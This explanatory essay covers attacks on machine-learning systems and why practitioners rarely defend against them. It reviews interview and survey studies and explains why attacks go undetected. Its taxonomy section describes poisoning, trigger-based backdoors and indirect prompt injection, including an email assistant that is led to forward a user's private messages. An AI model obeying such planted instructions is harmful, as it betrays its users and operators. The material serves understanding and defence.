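# Why practitioners give attacks on machine-learning systems low priority

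## What is an attack on a machine-learning system?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems. An attack is an attempt to make such a system err, to make it leak information it holds, or to copy it. Much of the early work, in the 2000s, dealt with spam filters and computer worm detection. The field has since grown very large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

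Industry has shown much less interest. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* and found that almost none had tested a model against an attacker, or thought of doing so, before releasing it. Whether that is negligent or sensible depends on what an attacker needs to succeed and how much a successful attack would harm the victim. Both vary a good deal between kinds of attack.

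### Training and use

A machine-learning model is a function learned from examples instead of written as rules by a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match known answers as closely as possible. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) describes this as finding parameters ω such that f(X, ω) = Y, where X are the training inputs and Y their correct answers. The trained model is then meant to satisfy f(Xₜ, ω) ≈ Yₜ for new inputs Xₜ that it receives in use. The second relation is approximate, and every useful model gets some new inputs wrong.

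In this hypothetical example, a payment company trains a fraud model on past payments that its staff labelled honest or fraudulent. The model then approves or declines each new payment. Each month, it scores 1,000,000 payments averaging 50 dollars and wrongly approves 1,000 fraudulent ones, which costs the company 50,000 dollars. An attacker then finds a repeatable way past the model, such as using a certain type of merchant at a certain hour. The attacker makes 200 more payments of 2,000 dollars each, and the company loses another 400,000 dollars.

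### The main kinds of attack

The payment attacker has used evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Evasion requires control over the input and usually some ability to see the model's responses, but no access to the training data. Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. An attacker has less freedom to alter a payment, because it must still be valid and get the thief something worth having.

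Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. The attacker must be able to insert or change some of the records or their labels. This is hard to do in a closed database, so Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. It is easier when a company retrains its model on recent user activity or collects training data from the open web. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed address on the list and replace the content there.

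A backdoor is poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker typically needs to control some of the training data and a later input that will contain the trigger, though a supplier of a ready-made model can build the backdoor in directly. In a 2017 demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. In the payment company's case, the trigger might be an odd string of characters in the reference field.

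Some attacks extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. In membership inference, an attacker queries a model to learn whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker must already have the record, or a close match, and be able to see the model's answers, preferably with confidence scores. The method works because training reduces the model's error especially on the training records, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that it was one of them. Membership is not sensitive information for many models, but it is enough to disclose a person's diagnosis if the training data came from a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

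Model stealing means copying a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and training a substitute on the answers. The attacker needs only the ability to send enough queries. NIST calls this model extraction, a term that also covers learning a model's architecture or parameters. The copy will not be exact, but it can perform about as well as the original and save the attacker the cost of developing a model. Vassilev and colleagues note that stealing is often a step towards another attack. An attacker can work out evasions privately on the substitute and then try them on the real model, since inputs that fool one model frequently fool another trained for the same task.

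Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in text the model reads, and the model may follow them against its operator's wishes. Sometimes the attacker is the user, typing into the chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and only has to place text where the model will later read it, such as in an email or on a web page. Researchers have shown that this can make an email assistant forward a user's private messages. The risk is greater with agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, because an injected instruction can then lead to an action, not just a bad answer.

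### Who attacks, with what access, and at what expected cost

To decide which of the possible attacks to worry about, a company needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can see or change. The payment company's threat model could describe a thief outside the firm who wants goods at someone else's expense, chooses the merchant, the amount and the hour, and sees only whether each payment goes through. Evasion is the attack that suits this thief. If the attacker were instead a dishonest contractor who labels past payments for the training set, the obvious concern would be poisoning, even though the machine-learning model is the same.

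How much the attacker knows also matters. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs but doesn't know the model's inner workings. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and the parameters. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the white-box setting mainly to learn how a system performs against the strongest possible attacker. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they run through the interface that ordinary customers use.

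Black-box access also varies in how much it reveals. If a service returns a confidence score, the attacker can see whether each change to the input helped a little, which is much harder to learn from only "approved" or "declined". Recent evasion methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the same taxonomy. That figure comes from research experiments and can't safely be applied to the payment company, where each query is an attempted payment that uses up a card number and may prompt an investigation, although a thief with a supply of stolen cards can tolerate some failures.

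Even a realistic attack may not be worth much attention if it is improbable or would cause little loss. The usual measure of both is expected loss, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss it would cause. NIST's definition of risk uses the same two factors, the extent of the threat and the severity of the outcome, but does not require multiplying them. Suppose the payment company puts the chance of the 400,000-dollar attack at 5 per cent in any month. The expected loss is then 20,000 dollars a month, well below the 50,000 dollars that it loses to fraud anyway. The two losses would be equal if the chance were 12.5 per cent.

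Expected loss is easy to calculate once its inputs are known. The company can estimate the cost of an attack from its own payment limits, but it has no comparable source for the probability. Anyone who gives attacks a low or high priority has assumed a probability, even if they never wrote it down. Expected loss is also an average, so it treats a 5 per cent chance of losing 400,000 dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of 20,000 dollars, which a large bank may accept but a small firm may not.

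### What does not count as an attack on a model

Models often fail when no one is attacking them. A fraud model may decline an honest customer who is travelling abroad, or lose accuracy because shopping habits have changed since its training. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their taxonomy. Grosse and colleagues also separate safety (benign failures) from security (failures that an attacker induces), a distinction that practitioners often blur.

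The payment example shows why attacks are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. The 1,000 fraudulent payments that slip through every month count as ordinary errors, even though dishonest people made them, because thieves tried stolen cards and the model caught some and missed others. The 200 large payments are different because the attacker has learned something about which payments pass and chooses accordingly. Some cases are less clear. A thief who gets one payment through by luck and then tries the same thing again has arguably begun to attack the model, even without knowing anything about machine learning.

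Conventional break-ins are also distinct from attacks on the model. Someone who steals a password and deletes the fraud model from its server does serious damage without exploiting how the model learns or decides. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, held 15 interviews at European start-ups and report that a participant might start a sentence on evasion and end it on cryptographic keys.

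The term "AI security" also causes confusion, particularly in surveys of security managers. It can refer to attacks on AI systems, attacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI, or employees pasting confidential data into a chatbot. Survey headlines seldom distinguish between these meanings. The preliminary draft of a cybersecurity guide, on which NIST invited comments until January 2026, separates securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks and using AI for defence.

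The definition matters because some of the AI figures in IBM's annual data-breach study (2026) don't concern attacks on models. One in four malicious breaches involved attackers using AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malicious software, and these breaches cost 6 million dollars on average. Cybersecurity Dive reported from the same study that 43 per cent of security incidents involved shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

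The relevant figure is the more than 20 per cent of organisations that reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Even this figure covers more than attacks on the models themselves. According to DBTA's *IBMs Cost of a Data Breach Report Finds 56 percent Increase*, the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and badly configured cloud services (27 per cent), which are weaknesses in the systems around a model. All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, so the share doesn't measure how often companies in general face such attacks. IBM sells security products, which is another reason to be cautious about its headline numbers.

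### Data scientists and security engineers

Defending models against attacks is not clearly the job of either data scientists or security engineers. Data scientists gather and clean data, train models and test them on examples held back from training. They usually judge a model by its average performance on inputs that resemble past data. Security engineers control access to systems, repair known weaknesses and watch for intruders. They assume that somebody is looking for the weakest point and will keep using it once they find it. A data scientist may consider 1,000 missed frauds in a million payments a good result, but a security engineer would want to know whether anyone can cause a miss at will, which the monthly error count does not show.

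The two aims can also conflict. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, which is average-case performance, and robustness, which is worst-case performance. Training a model to withstand altered inputs usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal ones. A data scientist who makes a model more robust will therefore usually lower its accuracy, which is the measure the employer judges it by.

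Few people know both machine learning and security well. Several people interviewed by Mink and colleagues regarded the two as entirely separate fields. Of the 139 practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 82 per cent reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5 per cent of security and 28.7 per cent of adversarial machine learning. The last figure is probably too high for the profession at large, because the researchers recruited partly in an online community for a software toolbox that tests models against attacks, and some people who declined to take part said they did not know enough about the subject.

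## How seriously do practitioners take these attacks?

In six studies published between 2020 and 2026, people who build or secure machine-learning systems answered questions about attacks on models. They often agreed that the subject mattered, but few expected an attack soon and very few had put a specific defence in place.

Taking an attack seriously can mean having heard of it, thinking it relevant, expecting it to happen or doing something about it. A data scientist at the payment company could rate evasion as highly relevant to fraud models but think it unlikely this year and have no defence against it. The studies did not all ask about the same thing, so their figures can differ a good deal without conflicting.

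### The first interviews, 2020 to 2022

In the earliest study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft team interviewed 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and all had relatively mature machine-learning projects. The sample therefore leaned towards organisations with more reason than most to think about attacks.

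Interviewees at all 28 organisations considered the security of AI systems important to their business, but only three organisations were securing their machine-learning systems at the time. Twenty-two were not, and interviewees at three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem, and five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and was mainly worried about malware and phishing emails aimed at particular employees.

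The paper's introduction gives the number of organisations without the right tools as 25 of 28, but its findings give 22 of 25. The larger count seems to include the three that did not answer properly, so 22 of 25 is safer to use.

Kumar and colleagues also asked each organisation to pick the one attack that would affect it most. Ten picked poisoning, 6 model stealing, 4 backdoors, 4 model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), 3 membership inference and 2 evasion. That makes 29 picks from 28 organisations. The paper's list of organisations by sector also adds up to 29, so the team may have counted one organisation twice. One extra pick can't change which attack came first, but the gaps lower down the list are too small to rely on.

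The question was about damage, not likelihood, which may be why poisoning came so far ahead of evasion even though evasion needs less access. Publicity probably played a part too. The team suggests that organisations were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users, and a financial technology firm mentioned Tay when explaining its choice.

A year later, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) used an online survey to study practitioners' awareness of security and privacy. According to Grosse and colleagues, awareness was low overall, but higher among people who developed models than among those who only applied them. The survey combined attacks on models, privacy and ordinary cybersecurity into one score, so a low score does not show how much people knew about attacks on models. Grosse and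 colleagues give the sample size as 83, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 72.

The 15 start-up interviews by Bieringer and colleagues cover fewer people in more detail. Eight of the participants were managers, and 9 of the 14 who returned a questionnaire had a doctorate. All the participants worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, because the two large multinationals that the researchers approached refused after internal risk assessments. The researchers date the interviews to April through July 2019, but they also say they held them remotely because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong.

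These participants accepted ordinary break-ins as a fact but were much more sceptical about attacks on models. About half doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and almost a third thought that protection was somebody else's job. On the questionnaire, 13 of 14 listed performance among their company's goals for machine learning, and 6 listed security. More than a third of this very small group nevertheless felt insecure about attacks on models.

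A count of these start-ups' defences will be far higher if it includes every measure that happens to help, rather than only deliberate ones. Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned some protection, and all 13 named an ordinary measure such as encryption or passwords. Eight also mentioned a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, but often they had adopted it for another reason. For example, two retrained their models to improve them, while two others saw retraining as a protection.

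### What 139 practitioners expected and had seen

Interviews with 15 people or at 28 organisations can't give reliable percentages. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues comes closer, with 139 respondents from at least 26 countries. They answered an anonymous online questionnaire of 32 questions, and about 65 per cent were machine-learning engineers, machine-learning researchers or data scientists. The questions concerned industrial practice, but as many as 35 respondents may have been academics without industry experience.

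The survey asked respondents how likely they were to fall victim to an attack on their AI systems within 12 months. Almost half (49.6 per cent) rated the likelihood as low or very low, and 17.2 per cent rated it as high or very high. The remaining third presumably chose the middle of the scale or gave no answer. The question covered only likelihood, so a respondent who answered "low" could still have thought that an attack would be disastrous.

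An earlier study by Mirsky and colleagues, which Grosse and colleagues compare with their own, suggests greater alarm. The 22 organisations in it considered 24 of 33 "offensive AI" techniques a significant threat, and Mirsky and colleagues expected such techniques to appear within a year. But offensive AI includes attackers' own use of AI, so an organisation could be very worried about it without worrying about attacks on its own models.

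Another question asked whether respondents had already experienced a circumvention of their AI systems, and 17.3 per cent (24 people) said yes. This figure is almost the same as the share expecting an attack, but it comes from a separate question and covers the past without a time limit. It also overstates the number of attacks on models, as the respondents' own descriptions show:

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
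|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An ordinary security incident, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Not all of the five attacks (3.6 per cent of the sample) are certain. Three were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents themselves doubted were intentional. The remaining two attacks were poisoning. One was described only vaguely. In the other, workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. Without the two vehicle cases, the share falls to 3 of 139 respondents, or 2.2 per cent. But some of the nine unclear answers may refer to real attacks, so the share could also be higher than 3.6 per cent.

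Before mentioning any particular attack, the questionnaire asked respondents an open question about the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI. They mostly named problems other than attacks on models. The researchers sorted the answers into topics, and one answer could fall under several. They found 52 mentions of data problems, many as vague as "data security", 35 of ordinary security problems such as access control, and 21 of attacks on models. Poisoning came up seven times, evasion three times and model stealing once.

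Later in the questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of five real attacks and rated how relevant each was. The researchers also included an attack they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than every real attack. Some still expressed high concern about it, but the result suggests that most were not simply agreeing with whatever they read. Poisoning was again the greatest concern, as it had been for the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed.

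### Do people who know more worry more?

Practitioners' low concern may simply come from ignorance, in which case training would make them more concerned. Grosse and colleagues tested this by comparing the 40 respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning with the 99 who did not. The knowledgeable group was significantly more concerned about each of the real attacks. It also reported more safeguards (p = 0.0024, meaning that if the two groups were alike, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 400 samples).

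The same group was no more likely to expect an attack on its own systems within the year (p = 0.5) or to have experienced one (p = 0.15). Knowledge of attacks therefore went with seeing them as relevant, but not with expecting one. This is reasonable, because someone can learn how poisoning works and why it matters without learning how many people are trying it.

General knowledge of machine learning was less strongly linked to concern, and the link was statistically significant only for evasion and membership inference. Respondents in technical roles were no more concerned than those in other roles. The paper lists 48 respondents as technical and 91 as non-technical, but these labels appear to be swapped, since engineers, researchers and data scientists alone total about 90. If that is the only error, the finding of no difference still holds.

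As Grosse and colleagues note, it is unclear whether knowing about attacks makes people worry or worrying leads them to read about attacks. The type of employer could also explain both. The 15 respondents at IT security companies were significantly more concerned than the rest about backdoors, evasion and membership inference, and people in such companies are also more likely to know about attacks. The study recruited partly through a model-testing community, which makes these explanations harder to separate, and it relied on respondents' own reports of what they knew.

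Similar doubts apply to the safeguards. Respondents reported more safeguards if they had experienced a circumvention, if they expected an attack or if their organisation had been running models for longer. An established machine-learning department probably has both knowledgeable staff and more procedures, but the staff's knowledge may not be the reason for the procedures. The count ran from zero to seven and covered general measures such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so a company could score well without having made any model harder to fool.

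Surveying the same people before and after training would help settle the matter. So would assigning training at random and then checking what people did with their models, as well as how concerned they said they were.

Mink and colleagues can't settle it either, but their 21 interviews give examples of practitioners' limited knowledge. They recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security or privacy. Participants needed at least a year's experience of developing predictive models, or gathering data for them, in a company. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Some of those who claimed to know the subject had confused it with generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other to produce realistic images or other data.

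Participants who had heard of attacks had mostly come across them by accident, through podcasts, blogs or social media. None had learned about them in an online course or workplace compliance training. The three who had studied the subject at university could each name at least one threat, but none of them could describe a concrete defence, so knowing about attacks might make practitioners more concerned without making any model safer.

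The interviewers explained the subject to every participant partway through the interview, so they could see how people reacted. Several participants became interested, and one wanted to look for courses. Others still thought it was outside their field. These reactions are weak evidence that learning about the subject raises concern in some people, since participants may have been interested only out of politeness and forgotten about it the next day.

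#### The 2026 claim about security backgrounds

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that concern about attacks is linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. They recruited participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's student-alumni network. Their text and summary table both report that concern was linked to security experience, security education and privacy education, but not to privacy experience, machine-learning experience or machine-learning education. However, the counts in the appendix do not support this conclusion.

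The first difficulty is the meaning of "concern". The appendix compares people's backgrounds with how relevant they considered security to be in machine learning, on a scale from "extremely relevant" to "not relevant". Someone can consider security extremely relevant to the field without being worried about any attack. The paper also gives the wrong number for this question, since the question with that number asks whether machine learning is essential in today's computing.

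Kakkad and colleagues made a more serious mistake in calculating their p-values. They used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for very small samples. Given the size of each group and the number of people who gave each answer, the test calculates the p-value by adding up the probabilities of all arrangements that are no more probable than the observed one. The paper instead gives the probability of the observed arrangement alone, which can be small even when nothing unusual has happened. For example, the most likely result of tossing a fair coin 100 times is exactly 50 heads, but its probability is only about 8 per cent.

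Recalculating the six tests from the printed counts gives very different results:

| Background | Value in the paper | Probability of the observed arrangement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
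| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Three of the published values are also wrong as probabilities of a single arrangement, most obviously the one for privacy education, which should be 0.177, not 0.001. Even if no background made any difference, six independent tests would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive at that threshold.

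The answers do not even trend in the direction of the paper's conclusion. Only 1 of the 7 people with a security education considered security extremely relevant to machine learning, compared with 3 of the 5 without one. Of the 4 people with a machine-learning education, 3 considered it extremely relevant, compared with 1 of the 8 without one. The appendix labels the table for this second comparison with a different question number, and only the matching result identifies it. With 12 people, neither pattern deserves much weight. Kakkad and colleagues warn that the sample is too small to generalise from and that many participants had studied at the same university. Their study adds nothing to Grosse and colleagues' work on the question of who worries most.

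### Language models and the position in 2026

The older studies contain little about prompt injection, which was not among the 11 attacks on the list Kumar and colleagues used or the five Grosse and colleagues asked about. By 2026 many employees were using language models at work, including some whose job is to detect attacks.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for intrusions. The participants came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers, chief information security officers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. All the participants had used language models, 19 of them through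 commercial cloud services at work or privately.

The researchers asked participants to rate five risks of using language models in security work: invented information, bias, declining performance, overreliance on the output, and data leakage. They left out prompt injection and data poisoning because they wanted to cover consequences, not methods of attack. Many participants raised these attacks anyway and were very concerned about them. One analyst believed that an attacker could take over a model completely through prompt injection and that no reliable defence existed. An engineer considered the risk high for models open to the public and lower for private ones. A red teamer wanted written procedures for responding to attacks on language models, and pointed out that a model run on the company's own servers can still be a target.

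This concern contrasts with the view of the analyst who called such attacks futuristic in 2020. Concerns that practitioners raise without being asked are also better evidence that they take an attack seriously than high ratings on a researcher's list. Prompt injection may be easier for security staff to understand than evasion or poisoning, because it resembles older attacks in which a program runs hostile input as a command, and they can see the danger without understanding how models are trained.

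Participants never rated prompt injection, so the interviews do not show where it ranks among their worries. In almost all the interviews, they rated excessive reliance highest of the five listed risks. They feared above all that a tired or hurried analyst would trust a wrong answer and miss a real intrusion, which can happen without any attack on the model. Many were keen to adopt language models despite their doubts, citing competitive pressure.

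Thurner and colleagues spoke to people who use language models to defend other systems. Developers who build products on language models may see prompt injection differently, because they decide what the model can read and which tools it can use. They may know more about the danger, but they also have to finish a product.

Two other surveys from 2026 measured practice instead of concern. IANS, a research firm for security managers, found that 29 per cent of respondents to one of its benchmarks had done adversarial testing. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that 71 per cent of its respondents had run no AI incident exercise. The two figures aren't comparable, because adversarial testing looks for weaknesses before an attack, while an incident exercise rehearses what to do afterwards. Both activities also cover more than attacks on a trained model.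 An AI incident exercise could, for example, cover an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot but not evasion.

### How far the samples reach

None of the interview studies drew a random sample, and their recruitment methods biased the results in different directions. Kumar and colleagues interviewed many security firms, and Grosse and colleagues reached some people through a community already interested in attacks, so both probably found more awareness than practitioners in general have. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by not mentioning security, but their participants were young freelancers, aged 23 to 37, who may have had less say than permanent staff over how a company protects its models. Thurner and colleagues announced that their study was about language models, which would have attracted people interested in them, and most of their participants were in Western Europe.

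Both samples would be too small for precise estimates even if they had been chosen at random. Kumar and colleagues found 3 of 25 organisations securing their models, so with random selection the true share could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 per cent. In the study by Mink and colleagues, one person in 21 had implemented a defence, which gives a range of about 1 to 23 per cent. The ranges overlap almost entirely, and one study counted organisations while the other counted individuals, so they cannot show whether defences became rarer or more common between 2020 and 2023.

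Interviews are better for learning how people think than for counting how many think that way. If several data scientists independently describe security as a separate field, that view exists and could affect how companies build models. Mink and colleagues say they did not try to measure how common each view was. Their finding that almost nobody had a defence is still hard to dismiss, because people are more likely to exaggerate their precautions to an interviewer than to hide them.

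The best-supported finding is therefore that specific defences are scarce. Studies reported this in 2020 among mostly large organisations and again in 2023 among freelancers, with different interviewers and recruitment methods. The evidence on whether practitioners expect attacks is weaker, because the 49.6 per cent who considered an attack unlikely come from a single survey that predates the widespread use of language models at work. None of these studies tested the respondents' own models or examined who could access them, so the results don't show which practitioners are wrongly complacent and which have models that really are poor targets.

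## Why are attacks on models hard to notice, and what does never having seen one prove?

Few practitioners report having seen an attack on one of their models. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people, and only five described anything like one. Going a long time without seeing an attack is good evidence of safety if people would have noticed one. People usually notice a burglary because something is missing or broken, but they can easily miss an attack on a model.

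### How an attack escapes notice

A fooled model gives the same kind of answer as one that is working properly. When the payment company's fraud model lets through a payment on a stolen card, it outputs "approved", as it would for an honest customer. Nothing crashes and no error message appears. A high confidence score doesn't rule out an attack, since the attacker may have chosen the input to produce one.

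The company has to learn the true outcome to know that the answer was wrong, and it usually does so when the cardholder reads a statement and disputes the charge. If disputes take six weeks on average to arrive, a thief who makes all 200 payments in one month will finish before most of the disputes come in. The company never learns some outcomes, because cardholders overlook small charges and it can't tell whether a payment it declined was honest. Membership inference and model stealing don't require wrong answers, so even learning every outcome immediately would not reveal them.

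Average accuracy also changes very little. The model misses 1,000 frauds in 1,000,000 payments before the attack and 1,200 in 1,000,200 during it. If these were its only errors, its accuracy would fall from 99.90 to 99.88 per cent. The monthly fraud loss would rise from 50,000 to 450,000 dollars. The finance department would certainly ask about that increase, but the total would not show whether thieves had learned to get past the model or there were just more of them. A more patient thief who took 50 dollars 20 times a month would add only 1,000 dollars to the loss, which probably nobody would ask about.

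The data a model receives also change for innocent reasons. In December, the company's customers spend more per purchase and shop later at night, so a monitor that compares this month's payments with last month's may raise an alarm when nobody is attacking. The company may also mistake a thief's large late-night payments for seasonal shopping. If it then retrains its model before the disputes arrive, those payments may enter the training data labelled "honest", and the new model will be more likely to approve similar ones.

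A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Data scientists test a model on held-back examples, and if none contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor can score as well as one without. A trigger of eight lower-case letters and digits in the reference field has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a tester won't guess it by luck. Mink and colleagues point out that the tampering happens during data collection, while its effect appears only once the model is in use. Different teams often handle these stages. Several of the data scientists they interviewed did not know how colleagues had gathered or processed the data.

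The logs that security teams keep are mostly not designed to reveal attacks on models. An operating system, for example, can record each program that starts and send the record to a central system, where analysts look for unusual activity. This helps to catch malware, which has to run on a machine. The thief who evades the fraud model only sends payment requests through the normal channel, so they would look like ordinary purchases in the same logs. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that security engineers mostly could not detect attacks on models or respond to them. They called machine-learning environments "illegible" to security analysts and wanted developers to log important events in a form that analysts' existing tools could read.

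Logging every query would not always be enough to notice an attack. Suppose the payment company also sells its fraud scores to shops, and a competitor wants to copy the model with 10,000 queries. If the competitor spreads them over 50 accounts and 30 days, each account sends about seven queries a day, probably fewer than a real shop would send.

### What practitioners monitor

Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people, and none reported monitoring their models for attacks. Some monitored accuracy or general software measures. One participant's team occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier, while others waited for clients to report errors. Several did not monitor their models at all after release.

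These methods could reveal some attacks by accident. Mink and colleagues think that accuracy measures might show poisoning that makes a model much worse, and that repeated querying might also be detectable. Subtle attacks that need few interactions, such as some evasion attacks, could go unnoticed. When a client's complaint does reveal an attack, the client has already been harmed.

Testing before release has similar gaps. The participants used standard measures of average performance, and some also tested by hand. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input they liked. This comes closer to what an attacker does, but participants who tested unusual inputs mostly tried ones that an honest user might enter by mistake, such as negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences.

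Monitoring is also a burden even without looking for attacks. Naveed (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 machine-learning practitioners about monitoring in general. The practitioners found the tools complicated to set up and had trouble setting alert thresholds. They also complained of extra work and alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many alerts. They wanted improvements such as automatic creation of monitors, better support for tracking performance and fairness, and advice on fixing problems in running systems, none of which is specific to attacks.

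A team that has not looked for attacks can't cite the lack of sightings as a reason not to look. It may still have other good reasons not to monitor for them. Mink and colleagues' participants included people who forecast sales and predicted property prices, and an attacker may have had little to gain from some of their models.

### Attack or malfunction?

People who notice that a model has gone wrong may still not recognise an attack. Besides the two doubtful cases involving autonomous vehicles, Grosse and colleagues' survey includes an incident that a respondent called "kind of like a poisoning attack". One family of malware had become so common in the data that a new model performed worse than the previous one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter and may well be right, but an attacker could have caused the same drop by flooding the system with samples from that family.

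Some respondents classed the attack itself as a malfunction. Six of those who considered evasion relevant said it was not a security issue. One suggested it might be overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does poorly on new ones.

Respondents also confused one attack with another. When asked about membership inference, one described users who tested comments to learn which ones triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned so others could avoid the filters. This is preparation for evasion, not membership inference. It is also one of the few cases in the survey where someone clearly noticed people probing a model, perhaps because the users discussed it with each other.

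The difficulty predates the widespread use of machine learning. Grosse and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which managers introducing information systems ranked deliberate threats below accidental failures. They also cite research in which ordinary users did not distinguish system failures from outside attacks. The researchers who found this considered it a reasonable simplification for consumers.

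It is sometimes reasonable for a company too. Once the disputes come in, the payment company can label the 200 payments as fraud and retrain its model, which may close the gap even if nobody recognises the attack. But the thief can look for another gap, and staff who think they have fixed a malfunction won't be watching for that. The company's records will then list a model error, and its employees will truthfully say in a survey that they have never seen an attack.

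The vehicle cases show that people can mistake a malfunction for an attack, or an attack for a malfunction. Grosse and colleagues' count may include malfunctions that respondents reported as circumventions, and it presumably leaves out attacks that they didn't recognize, but nobody knows which number is larger.

### Most alerts would be false

The obvious remedy is a detector that flags suspected attacks. Suppose the payment company installs one that catches 90 per cent of the 200 attack payments and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so that it flags one in every 100 harmless payments. For simplicity, count all the month's other payments as harmless. The detector then produces 180 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

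180 / (180 + 10,000) = 1.8 per cent.

Staff would have to check about 56 false alerts for every real one because the base rate, the share of all payments that are attacks, is only 0.02 per cent. Even a small error rate on the other 99.98 per cent produces far more alerts than the attacks do. People who hear that a detector is right about 99 per cent of harmless payments tend to assume that an alert is probably real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

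Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to systems that watch computers for intruders. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system's performance. The same is true of the payment example:

| Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
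|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 180 | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 200 | 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 10% | 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

Catching every attack instead of 90 per cent barely changes the share of alerts that are real, but reducing false alarms by a factor of 100 makes most alerts real. These figures assume that an attack is under way. If attacks occur in only 5 per cent of months, the detector produces an average of 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a month, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real.

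A detector with many false alarms can still be worth having. Suppose staff check each alert before the payment goes through and recognise every real attack. In the month of the attack, they stop 180 payments of 2,000 dollars, saving 360,000 dollars. This is about 35 dollars per alert, enough to pay for a few minutes' checking. Averaged over all months, the saving is 18,000 dollars a month, or 1.80 dollars per alert, which probably isn't enough. Whether the detector is worth its cost therefore depends on how often attacks happen, which the company does not know.

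*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for security teams. Acting on every alert is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about their most pressing security challenges, one mentioned achieving security guarantees while reducing false positives.

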